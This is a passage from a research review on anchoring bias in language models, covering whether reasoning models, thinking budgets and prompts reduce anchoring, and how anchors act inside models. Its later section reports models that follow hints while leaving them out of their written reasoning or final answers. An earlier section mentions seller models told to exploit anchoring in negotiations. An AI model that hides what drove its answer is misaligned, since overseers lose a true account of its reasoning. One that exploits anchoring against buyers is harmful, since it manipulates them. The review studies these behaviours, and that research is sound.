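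Most of the improvement from small to large models is on the unrelated-number questions, where the number of anchored answers falls from 27 of 40 for Llama-3.2-1B to 2 of 40 for Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-R1 does no better than GPT-4o on these. On the higher-or-lower questions, even the best models were anchored about a third of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on only four fewer questions than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The anchors in these questions lie between half and twice the true value, so it is partly reasonable for a model that is uncertain of the answer to use them as hints.

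The average anchoring index on the higher-or-lower questions followed much the same pattern, at 0.340 for GPT-4o, 0.321 for Qwen3-235B and 0.278 for DeepSeek-R1. To save money, Huang and colleagues collected only 30 answers per question from Qwen3-235B here, instead of 100. With fewer answers, a real shift is less likely to pass the significance test, which may have slightly lowered Qwen3-235B's count of significant shifts.

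Changing the prompt for a small model made a larger difference than moving from GPT-4o to a reasoning model. With Anti-DP, the prompt that asks a model to set its own criteria and rethink, Llama-3.1-8B's total was 24.7%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's. But Llama did better than DeepSeek-R1 on the higher-or-lower questions and worse on the unrelated numbers.

### Negotiating, grading and pricing

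Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring than ordinary models. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, they simulated price negotiations between models, instructed the sellers to exploit the anchoring effect, and scored the negotiations on one objective and one subjective measure. They suggest that a long chain of thought weakens the effect. They found no significant correlation between a model's personality traits and its susceptibility to anchoring.

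An opening price in a negotiation is an informative anchor, and a model acting as the buyer can resist it for reasons other than careful thought. The model may know more about what the product usually costs, or it may bargain harder. The comparison is evidence that these reasoning models resisted the anchor more, but weaker evidence that their reasoning was the cause.

DeepSeek-R1 did less well as a grader. When Kapetanovic and colleagues put a random earlier score in the prompt, its grades fell by an average of 0.269 points on the five-point scale, the third-largest drop among their eight models. The grades of two ordinary models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, fell by only 0.025 and 0.009 points, respectively. On SynAnchors, DeepSeek-R1 was less anchored than Llama-3.1-8B, so which of the two is more anchored depends on the task.

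DeepSeek-R1's grades were also more spread out than most, so the drop in its average grade equals only 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 for Llama-3.2-3B, whose average fell by nearly the same number of points. The share of passing grades fell by 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.4 for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-R1 was trained to reason about each text, but an irrelevant number still lowered its grades.

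Model size did not predict resistance to anchoring in this experiment either. The three Llama models moved by 0.254, 0.009 and 0.025 points in order of size, and the two models that moved most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, were among the most capable. One possible reason is that grading requires judgment. A large model may have memorized how many trees there are in the Amazon, but not the right score for a summary it has never seen.

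Anchoring can also fall sharply between two ordinary models. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) reports a pricing test in which the anchoring index was 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5, a later and larger model that was not trained to reason. If GPT-4.5 had been a reasoning model, the same drop would have looked like a benefit of reasoning. The other models in the test gave the same answer every time, whatever the anchor. With only one pricing scenario, this could mean that they resisted the anchor or that they settled on a round price that a small pull was not enough to change.

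### Size, knowledge and training data

Huang and colleagues did not test an ordinary counterpart of either reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's counterpart is DeepSeek-V3, and Qwen3-235B's is the same model with thinking mode off. The table instead compares DeepSeek-R1 with models that differ from it in size, maker and training data. Both reasoning models are also newer than GPT-4o.

DeepSeek-R1 had also generated most of the test questions, and a model may have more information about topics it generated itself. It is unclear how much this affected the results.

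Knowledge is the most serious of these problems because it can eliminate anchoring completely. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b showed no anchoring on known facts but scored near the opposite end of the index on invented quantities. This difference is far larger than any between the models on SynAnchors. In 3 to 4% of its answers on invented quantities, the model still rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

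A simple calculation shows how little extra knowledge it would take to explain DeepSeek-R1's lead. Suppose a model has an index of 0 on every question it can answer from memory and 0.9 on every other question. With 60 questions, each additional answer it knows lowers its average index by:

0.9 ÷ 60 = 0.015

GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's averages differ by 0.062. If DeepSeek-R1 knew roughly four more answers, that would explain the whole difference, even if reasoning had no effect. Models also have partial knowledge, so the true number could be different, but it would not need to be large.

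The same problem affects what looks like the largest difference so far. In Jhang's experiment, Qwen3-8B's answers with thinking off nearly matched the random anchors, while the anchors had almost no effect on gpt-oss-120b's. This doesn't show that reasoning nearly eliminates anchoring, because gpt-oss-120b has about 15 times as many parameters and had probably learned many more of the answers. On the invented quantities, which it could not have learned, its index was about as high as Qwen3-8B's, although the two experiments used different anchors and slightly different versions of the index.

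Confidence could make the comparison misleading in a similar way. Owusu and Feldman found that confident models resist anchors even when the models are wrong, so a reasoning model could do better just because it is more confident.

However, knowledge is not always separate from reasoning. One SynAnchors question asks how many billion pieces of plastic packaging UK homes throw away each year. A model that has never seen the figure could start from the UK's roughly 28 million households, guess that each throws away 60 pieces a week, and multiply by 52 to get about 87 billion. If reasoning lets a model work out an answer it could not recall, and that answer protects it from the anchor, the protection comes partly from the reasoning.

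Huang and colleagues may have widened this gap by telling every model to answer concisely and avoid full sentences. This left the ordinary models little room to write out a calculation like this, while the reasoning models could still do it in their thinking before they answered. An ordinary model allowed to write out its steps might have done better, although chain-of-thought prompting did not help GPT-4o on Lou and Sun's forecasting questions.

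A fairer comparison would match the models on their accuracy without an anchor. This is not possible for the higher-or-lower questions, because Huang and colleagues collected unanchored answers only for the unrelated-number ones. Another option would be to compare the models on questions with no right answer to remember, such as what they would pay for a cinema ticket. Jhang classed only 36 of the 60 higher-or-lower questions as factual items with a definite true value. If reasoning models had the same advantage on questions of taste as on factual ones, knowledge would be a less likely explanation. The published results do not separate the two kinds of question.

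It also matters whether the anchor could be evidence. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, which Borjigin and colleagues presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and inserts them into the prompt in several ways. This separation could help distinguish models that ignore only irrelevant numbers from those that also ignore useful ones.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary sibling from the same family is the most direct way to remove differences in size and training data. Kraishan did this for four families and found no reasoning model that was less biased than its sibling across six biases, including anchoring. Kraishan also cites an earlier comparison by Knipper and colleagues, in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were more resistant to framing, the effect of wording the same choice as a gain or a loss,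 but had no comparable advantage on the other biases. An average over several biases can hide a benefit for anchoring alone, but these results give little reason to expect reasoning training to make a model less biased in general.

### Models from the second half of 2026

The newest models in these studies are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Jhang tested in October and November 2026. The low indices of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are good news for people who use the models to look up facts. It is unclear whether reasoning lowered them, because the companies do not show how much either model thinks before it answers, and Jhang did not test an ordinary model of the same generation and size. No one appears to have compared reasoning and ordinary models released in the second half of 2026 yet.

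SynAnchors may no longer be hard enough for such a comparison. Six of the ten questions Jhang used to screen for known answers came from SynAnchors, and neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor Gemini 3.8 Flash passed. A new model could therefore score close to zero on the old questions and still follow an anchor when asked about something it cannot know, such as next week's sales.

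## Varying how long one model thinks

A cleaner test of whether thinking reduces anchoring is to vary only how long one model thinks about the same questions. If thinking corrects for the anchor, longer thinking should produce a smaller shift. Kraishan tested this prediction in October 2026.

### Thirty management decisions

Kraishan took 30 short scenarios from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a plan because of what has already been put into it), the availability heuristic (judging by what comes easily to mind) and confirmation bias.

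In one of the benchmark's anchoring scenarios, the model plays a marketing manager who must decide what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service package on social media. It chooses from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The anchored version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The scenario contains no other figures, and there is no true answer for a model to remember or calculate.

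Kraishan ran each version of each scenario ten times and compared the averages using the signed score. Suppose a model picks 30% in six unanchored runs and 40% in the other four, averaging 34%. After the question about 87%, it picks 50% seven times and 60% three times, averaging 53%. The average rises by 1.9 options on a scale with ten steps, so the score is 0.19. On these questions, a score of 0.19 always means a shift of 19 percentage points. The weight on the anchor in the linear model would be 19 ÷ (87 − 34), or 0.36.

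The seven models came from four families. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 always think, so Kraishan compared them with their non-thinking counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, Kraishan compared each model with thinking on and off. Kraishan counts Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking as two of the seven.

### Requested and actual thinking

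Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and made 12,350 calls in total. The table gives the average number of tokens the models actually used.

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

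Only Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within the limits, and it never came close to the two higher ones. For GPT-5.1, the service that relayed the requests converted each limit into an effort level, and all three positive limits produced the same amount of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024 limit in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. Both also kept thinking at a limit of 0, so Kraishan left those runs out.

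Kraishan used the actual token counts rather than the requested limits, and estimated how much the score changed with each doubling of the count. An analysis based on the limits would have treated GPT-5.1 as thinking eight times as long at the top setting as at the lowest positive one.

Even so, the experiment is closer to a comparison of thinking on and off than to a test of gradually longer thinking. On the logarithmic scale Kraishan used, Claude Haiku 4.5's step from 0 to 437 tokens counts as almost nine doublings, while the step from 437 to 620 counts as half of one. Raising the limit eightfold lengthened DeepSeek-R1's average thinking by only 4% and Qwen3's by 9%, so the experiment barely tests whether these two models would anchor less if they thought for longer.

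An effort setting can be just as misleading, because the model may not think visibly even at maximum effort. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5 on forced choices between options. The model produced visible thinking in none of 720 calls at medium effort and in 21.8% of calls at maximum effort. In a separate set of calls, in Korean and with the thinking setting specified explicitly, it did so in 68.3%. A comparison of medium and maximum effort that ignored these counts would mostly compare answers given without visible thinking at either level.

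Turning thinking off may not remove all reasoning either. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), a model trained to work in both modes wrote much longer answers with thinking off than a model trained only to answer directly. Kraishan's logs show no thinking tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 at a limit of 0, but these counts exclude the visible answer, where a model may have written out some reasoning. If so, the difference between thinking on and off would look smaller than it is.

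### Results for the six biases together

Kraishan's two main tests pool all 30 questions. The first compares the absolute size of the score between reasoning models and their siblings. The reasoning models were slightly more biased in all four families, by 0.031 on average, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .157). The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so any overall benefit of reasoning is probably very small.

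The second test looks for a trend within each reasoning model. No model became reliably less biased as it thought more. GPT-5.1 became more biased by one statistical test (p = .018) but not by another (p = .184).

These pooled results are weaker evidence about anchoring than they seem, because loss aversion and framing dominate any average of absolute sizes. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly ran in the direction psychologists expect of people. The average score was −0.586 for loss aversion and −0.336 for framing, so on those biases the models moved in the opposite direction, and by more than they moved toward the anchors.

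The pooled tests could even hide a reduction in anchoring. As Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 thought more, their signed scores drifted downward, by about 0.05 and 0.07 respectively between no thinking and their highest average amount of thinking. If every bias had shifted equally, the typical anchoring score would have fallen by a third or more. But the negative scores would have moved further from zero, so the average absolute size could have risen. The pooled figures cannot show whether this happened.

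### Results for anchoring alone

On the five anchoring questions, the average score was +0.163, a shift of about 16 percentage points. All seven models shifted in the expected direction, and the average was statistically significant after correction for testing six biases (p = .037).

Kraishan also tested whether anchoring alone changed with the number of thinking tokens and found no significant trend. The test used only five questions, so it could easily miss a moderate reduction. Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking had the highest average score, +0.20, and the thinking version of Qwen3 had the lowest, +0.11. This is weak evidence that thinking helps, because the models come from different families. Kraishan compared reasoning models with their siblings only on the six biases combined.

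A clear anchoring shift therefore remained in every model, including those that thought for well over 1,000 tokens. Thinking may still have affected the size of the shift.

### Restating the numbers

Kraishan's one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt lowered the average anchoring score by roughly a tenth (0.015).

The score fell on all five questions, by between 0.004 and 0.036, and in five of the seven models. It rose in DeepSeek-V3. The overall drop could still be chance. If the instruction did nothing and each question's score were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would move in the same direction one time in 16, or about 6%. Kraishan's main test, which also accounts for the size of the changes, gives p = .057. The 95% interval implied by that test runs from a reduction of 0.031 to a tiny increase, so even the largest reduction in that range would remove only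 about a fifth of the anchoring.

Kraishan also compared both anchored prompts with the same unanchored prompt, which did not include the instruction. Even without an anchor, the instruction might have changed the answers slightly, as the warning and the chain-of-thought instruction did when GPT-4.1 graded summaries.

If the reduction is real, it may come from listing many numbers rather than from drawing attention to the anchor. The answer options are numbers too, so a model that followed the instruction literally would also list the scale from 0% to 100%, which could make the anchor just one number among many. Asking the model to restate only the anchor would help separate the two explanations.

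Kraishan contrasts the restatement instruction, which lowered anchoring on every question, with extra thinking, which did not reliably lower it. Neither had a statistically significant effect, so the study does not show that restating works better, but the instruction is easy enough to use that it is worth testing on more questions.

### Other tests of the same model or family

A larger set of anchoring questions also shows little sign of a benefit from reasoning. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on multiple-choice questions, including anchoring questions built from 40 scenarios. Its results allow comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary models of the same family and size, although it did not switch thinking on and off. The score is the share of unbiased answers, so higher is better.

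| Reasoning model | Ordinary model | Anchoring: reasoning | Anchoring: ordinary | Framing: reasoning | Framing: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.776 | 0.723 | 0.818 | 0.602 |
| QwQ-32B-preview | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.845 | 0.602 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 32B version | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.728 | 0.723 | 0.865 | 0.602 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 14B version | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.690 | 0.703 | 0.826 | 0.365 |
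| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 70B version | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B version | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.551 | 0.542 | 0.705 | 0.415 |

The reasoning models score 0.25 higher on framing, on average. Three score higher on anchoring and three score lower, and the average difference is zero. A weakness of the comparison is that Knipper and colleagues did not also ask the anchoring questions without the anchor, so an answer near the anchor counted as biased even if the model would have given it anyway.

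Several other studies have switched thinking on and off in a single model, though none used numerical anchors. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave models 24 workplace decisions, such as whether to recheck something before going ahead. Before some of the decisions, the models read an account of things going well or badly elsewhere, which gave them no good reason to change their choice. After an account of things going well, Qwen3-32B chose the less cautious option more often, and this increase was 23.5 percentage points larger with thinking on than with it off. Accounts of things going badly also seemed to have a larger effect with thinking on, but that difference was uncertain. In some of its thinking, the model described the account as limited evidence and then used it to justify its choice.

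Thinking did not help models recognise bad numbers either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much sources influenced Qwen3-32B and three Claude 4.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Sources with impossible statistics had almost the same influence as sources with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off. Thinking made Claude Haiku 4.5 less influenced by sources overall, but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

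*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found the opposite when models judged other models' answers. Turning thinking on made the judgments more consistent under all six biases tested, including a tendency to follow the majority and a preference for longer answers, where consistency rose from 73.86% to 83.48%.

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) did use numerical anchors, but compared prompts instead of switching thinking on. Models that can process images rated street photographs from 0 to 10, and some photographs had text over them such as "Rate this image as 8/10". Three of the models also rated the photographs after an instruction to analyse them step by step, and their ratings still followed the numbers in the text.

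### Why comparisons between models look better for reasoning

Huang and colleagues compared eleven models, mostly on factual questions, and reasoning models did slightly better. On such questions, thinking can produce an answer to compare with the anchor. Thinking about a marketing budget brings up considerations such as the audience on social media or the cost of advertising, but none of them leads to a particular percentage, so the 87% in the question may still be the most specific number available to the model.

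This would also explain why thinking helped models judge other models' answers, because a judge can often find real differences in quality by checking. However, it does not explain two other results. A model could recognise an impossible statistic by thinking about it, but in *Trust, but Don't Verify* thinking made no difference. Some of Knipper and colleagues' anchoring questions are also factual, such as the average weight of a tool, yet the reasoning models in the table had no overall advantage.

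The other likely explanation is that reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in more than their thinking. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives an example from outside anchoring, a conversational quality it calls warm restraint. Comparisons between separate reasoning and chat models suggested that reasoning made this quality much worse. But when thinking was turned on and off in 11 models, it did no significant harm in any of them and significantly improved the quality in three. A comparison between models could overstate a benefit of reasoning in the same way.

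Takenami and colleagues found that the reasoning models o1 and QwQ were less anchored in price negotiations. This result is the hardest to fit with the others because price negotiations are not factual questions. But a negotiator has a reason to resist the other side's opening offer, and the managers in Kraishan's scenarios have no such opponent.

An experiment could separate these explanations by switching thinking on and off in one model and asking it anchored questions about both facts and budget decisions. If thinking helps mainly by supplying knowledge, it should reduce anchoring on facts the model can recall or work out, but not on budget decisions. If the advantage comes from other differences between models, switching thinking on should have little effect on anchoring in either kind of question.

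### Longer thinking, open answers and stronger models

Kraishan's results cover only fairly short thinking. The highest average for any question and setting was about 3,400 tokens, from Qwen3, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped at around 600 although it could have used 8,192. A model that thought for tens of thousands of tokens might consider the question without the anchor, but it might also find more reasons to stay near the anchor.

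Evidence from other tasks suggests that longer thinking is not always better. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer, although they stay accurate on standard arithmetic tests. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares five answers to each question, sorted by length. Longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy for every model and benchmark when the prompt contained misleading material, but with higher accuracy on two of the four benchmarks when it did not. The study did not control answer length, so some answers may have been long because the model was already confused.

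The multiple-choice format could also hide small changes. If a model leans toward 52% without an anchor and 54% with one, it may choose 50% both times. Averaging ten runs helps only if the model's choices vary between runs. A researcher who let the model answer with any number and used both high and low anchors could calculate an anchoring index for each amount of thinking and detect smaller differences.

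All of Kraishan's models are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Jhang's tests of newer models used factual questions, which the models may have been able to answer from memory. Budget decisions like Kraishan's would avoid that problem, because they have no correct percentage for a model to remember.

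## Why reasoning often leaves the shift in place

Longer thinking did not reliably reduce bias in Kraishan's experiment, and a chain-of-thought instruction made GPT-4.1's grades depend more on an irrelevant earlier score. But reasoning sometimes helps. The Anti-DP prompt roughly halved the number of higher-or-lower questions that anchored Llama-3.1-8B. To explain these mixed results, researchers have studied models' internal workings, the probabilities models give to possible answers, and the reasoning they write. Most studies of internal workings use small models, and most of the evidence on written reasoning comes from hints on multiple-choice questions, not from numerical anchors.

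### Tracing an anchor through a model

Activation patching, also called causal tracing, copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which of them affect the answer. Huang and colleagues used it on Llama-3.1-8B in three steps:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the anchored question normally. A program saves the activations for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the model's input for certain words, such as the anchor, "higher", "lower" and the subject of the question. The model can no longer read these words properly, so its prediction changes.
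3. In the restored run, the noise remains but the program puts back one saved activation, such as the anchor's at layer 5. If the prediction moves back toward the clean one, that activation carried information the model was using.

They compared predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

effect = divergence of corrupted run from clean run − divergence of restored run from clean run

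If the noise causes a divergence of 2.0 and restoring the anchor's activation at layer 5 reduces it to 1.4, the effect of that activation is 0.6.

Huang and colleagues traced ten questions that had already anchored the model, six of them higher-or-lower questions and four unrelated-number questions. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the first half of the model's 32 layers, and no more than the subject of the question did. The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had almost no effect.

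Ten questions are too few to generalise from. The measure also doesn't show whether the anchor pulled the estimate toward it, because restoring the anchor brings back all the information the model took from that word, including a rough indication of scale.

### Connections that carry the effect

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, from June 2026, measures the pull more directly. It uses 100 factual questions with nine possible answers each, including the true value and both anchors. The anchor appears in a line about a slot machine, and a string of Xs replaces it in the control prompt. The researchers tracked the difference between two of the model's scores, in logits:

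m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor's option

On average, anchors lowered m in all four models tested (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). The shifts in the average answer correspond to an anchoring index of roughly 0.34 for instruction-tuned Qwen and 0.09 for instruction-tuned Llama.

The researchers then ranked the models' components, and separately the connections between components, by their estimated effect on m. They kept the top-ranked ones at their values from the control prompt and set everything else to its values from the anchored prompt. If m is 3 with the control prompt, 1 with the anchor and 2.8 in this mixed run, the selected parts account for 90% of the anchor's effect.

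Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method of ranking connections recovered 92% to 97% of the effect, while methods that ranked whole components recovered 36% to 71%. Some of this gap is expected because connections are smaller and allow a more precise selection. But the gap still suggests that removing a single "anchoring component" would not work well as a way to reduce anchoring.

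Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections, and the connections selected for one worked almost as well for the other. Base and instruction-tuned models shared nearly as many, but the connections selected for one model did not transfer as well to the other. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the model's own top 5% recovered 92% of the effect, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered 29%.

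The important connections were mostly in the earlier layers in Llama, as in the previous tracing, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. In the *CogBias* steering experiments, another team (Huang and colleagues) needed strong changes in early layers to reduce the group of biases that includes anchoring. Random changes worked almost as well, so this result is weak evidence about where anchoring occurs.

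### How an early effect can outlast the reasoning

A model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes, and each time it can draw on the earlier text, including the anchor. A thousand tokens of thinking therefore give the anchor a thousand more chances to influence what comes next. The SynAnchors paper suggests that other information dilutes the anchor's shallow effect as a model reasons, but the early layers run throughout the reasoning, not only at its start.

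The anchor's influence can persist into the later layers even when the measured effect peaks early. Information from the anchor has to move to the position where the model writes its answer. Once it has moved, restoring the activation at the anchor's own position makes little difference, even if the answer still depends on the anchor.

The reasoning can also sustain the influence by itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They gave it multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer more often with the hint than without it, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning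 the hint.

They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of this reasoning and let it finish 100 times. The more of the original reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused most of it. Across their whole collection, the model wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

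The gradual increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because Macar and colleagues chose reasoning that ended in the wrong answer, and such reasoning would probably lead the model toward that answer even without a hint. The drop in "Wait" does not have this problem. Together, the results suggest that a hint can slightly bias many small choices toward one answer, leaving no obvious mistake for the model to find later.

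If numerical anchors work the same way, this would explain why a redacted copy of a prompt helped little in Christian and Mazor's experiment while the original was still in the conversation, and why a fresh copy of the model did better. It could also explain why step-by-step grading increased the effect of an earlier score, since the score could influence the grade again at every criterion. But an available anchor does not always change the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120b had an index of exactly 0 on facts it knew, even though the anchor stayed in the prompt.

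### When the model is unsure

A model's output probabilities show how an anchor affects all the possible answers, not only the one it gives. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% for questions such as the share of Asian countries in the United Nations. The six models were small and old, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 typically raised the average answer by 7.17 percentage points, an anchoring index of 0.13. The models wrote no reasoning before answering, so written reasoning could not have caused the shift.

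Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities of the answers. The prompt had four parts. The method added the anchor to each of the eight combinations of the other three and averaged the changes in log-probability. These estimates often didn't match the shift in the answers. In GPT-Neo-125M, higher anchors usually raised the average answer but lowered the anchor's estimated contribution. This may be because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers. If an anchor of 65 makes "65%" more likely and "10%" less likely, the changes can cancel out. The method also tests incomplete prompts, such as a comparison question with no number in it, which may not reflect how the model handles the full prompt.

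Owusu and Feldman tested what makes some answers easier to shift. They gave 50 factual questions to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For both the Llama and Qwen families, they used a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In one question, the models were told that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79, then chose Mahatma Gandhi's age at death from nine options ranging from 64 to 79.

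Owusu and Feldman defined certainty as the highest probability the model gave to any of the nine answers when the prompt had no anchor. They measured the anchor's effect as the total probability that moved between answers. If an anchor moves 10 percentage points from one answer to others, the effect is 0.10.

Across the 600 results, the anchoring effect was about 0.04 smaller for each one-standard-deviation increase in certainty. Accuracy made no significant difference after controlling for certainty (p = .48), so a model that was confidently wrong resisted the anchor about as well as one that was confidently right. The main findings held in an expanded test of 99 questions.

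The table gives the results for each model.

| Model | Change in effect per standard deviation of certainty | Extra effect of a high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | −0.055 | 0.056 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 0.035 |
| Llama, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | −0.066 | 0.023 |
| Qwen, base | −0.023 | 0.046 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −0.084 | 0.128 |
| Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | −0.017 | 0.025 |

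Owusu and Feldman conclude that post-training, the training applied to a base model, strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. When they combined results across models, the link was negligible in base models and clear in post-trained ones. But the table shows a large increase only for the instruction-tuned Qwen, and the link was already strong in the Llama base model. They note that the two base models' confidence levels are not comparable, so combining them can hide a link that exists in each.

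High anchors had a larger effect than low ones in all six models, and the difference was significant in four. If this holds more widely, two anchors at equal distances above and below the baseline would not fully cancel out. However, the anchors were not always equally far from the truth. Gandhi died at 78, for example, and the anchors were 64 and 79. The measure also counts changes away from the anchor as well as toward it. Instruction-tuned models moved toward the low anchor on only 50% to 64% of questions, so some of the measured effect of low anchors was not anchoring.

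Confidence may protect an answer from an anchor without reducing the anchor's effect on the logits. Suppose a model is choosing between two options, and an anchor always adds 1 logit to the score of one of them. If that option's probability starts at 50%, it rises to 73%. If it starts at 2%, it rises only to about 5%, so the confident model's answer hardly changes.

Reasoning should therefore help when it brings in knowledge that makes one answer much more likely than the rest, as it can for the UK's plastic waste but not for a marketing budget. This fits the finding that gpt-oss-120b resists anchors on known facts but nearly copies them on invented quantities.

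That contrast covers only the two extremes. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* notes that people with partial knowledge rely partly on an anchor, and that testing models for this would require questions of graded difficulty. Owusu and Feldman did not test reasoning either, since they scored the answers directly, even for the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Their results also suggest that if reasoning makes a model more confident in a wrong answer, anchoring could fall without the answer improving.

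### When the reasoning leaves out the cause

Researchers call written reasoning unfaithful when it omits something that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the main evidence to two earlier studies. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a cue, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models hints on multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

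Young's own figures are higher. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another model judged whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8%, almost twice the rate in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to possible changes in the model, and suggests that his hints were more explicit and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same responses differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, so the figures depend heavily on the classification method. Young also ran each prompt only once, so some answers may have switched by chance, in which case there was no influence from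 the hint to acknowledge.

Models also acknowledged a hint from a supposed leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. The second hint more closely resembles the earlier scores and decisions that anchor models in practice.

The models usually mentioned the hint more often in their thinking than in their final answers. In a rougher keyword count, the rates were about 87.5% and 28.6%. For gpt-oss-120b, they were 93.0% and 0.0%. A user who sees only the final answer could easily miss the hint's influence.

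More reasoning can make a model more open about a cue without making it less likely to follow it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measures how often models follow a cue without mentioning it:

unmentioned use = rate of following the cue × (1 − rate of mentioning it)

Suppose a model follows a cue 40% of the time and mentions it in half of those cases. It then uses the cue without mentioning it 20% of the time. If it starts mentioning the cue in three quarters of those cases, that figure falls to 10%, even though the model follows the cue as often as before. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly made them mention cues more often rather than follow them less often.

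Unfaithful reasoning could explain why a model fails to correct for a numerical anchor, because reviewing its reasoning would not reveal the anchor. If so, making the model mention the anchor should help. Kraishan tested something close to this with an instruction to restate every number, which had at most a small effect.

Huang and colleagues' study of DeepSeek-R1 on SynAnchors also suggests that leaving the anchor out of the reasoning is not the main problem. They used a language model to judge whether the reasoning explicitly mentioned the anchor, and found that mentions were less common on questions where DeepSeek-R1 was less anchored. They take this as a sign that other information had diluted the anchor. But this is only a correlation, and a model that already knows an answer has little need to discuss the anchor. Under either explanation, the reasoning often mentioned the anchor when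 it influenced the answer, so the model did not always overlook it.

### When the number looks like evidence

A model's reasoning may also mention the number in order to use it, much as Qwen3-32B's reasoning sometimes used the accounts it read before workplace decisions in Zheng and colleagues' study. The reasoning may then give the number too much weight.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows how reasoning can change such weights. Three Qwen models received evidence about the rate of some outcome and had to predict the next one. They then saw new results, and the size of the change in their predictions showed how many observations the original evidence was worth to them. In the usual formula, a stated rate r worth n observations combines with k successes in N new trials as follows:

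new estimate = (n × r + k) ÷ (n + N)

If a stated rate of 70% counts as five observations and one of the next five trials succeeds, the new estimate is (3.5 + 1) ÷ 10, or 45%.

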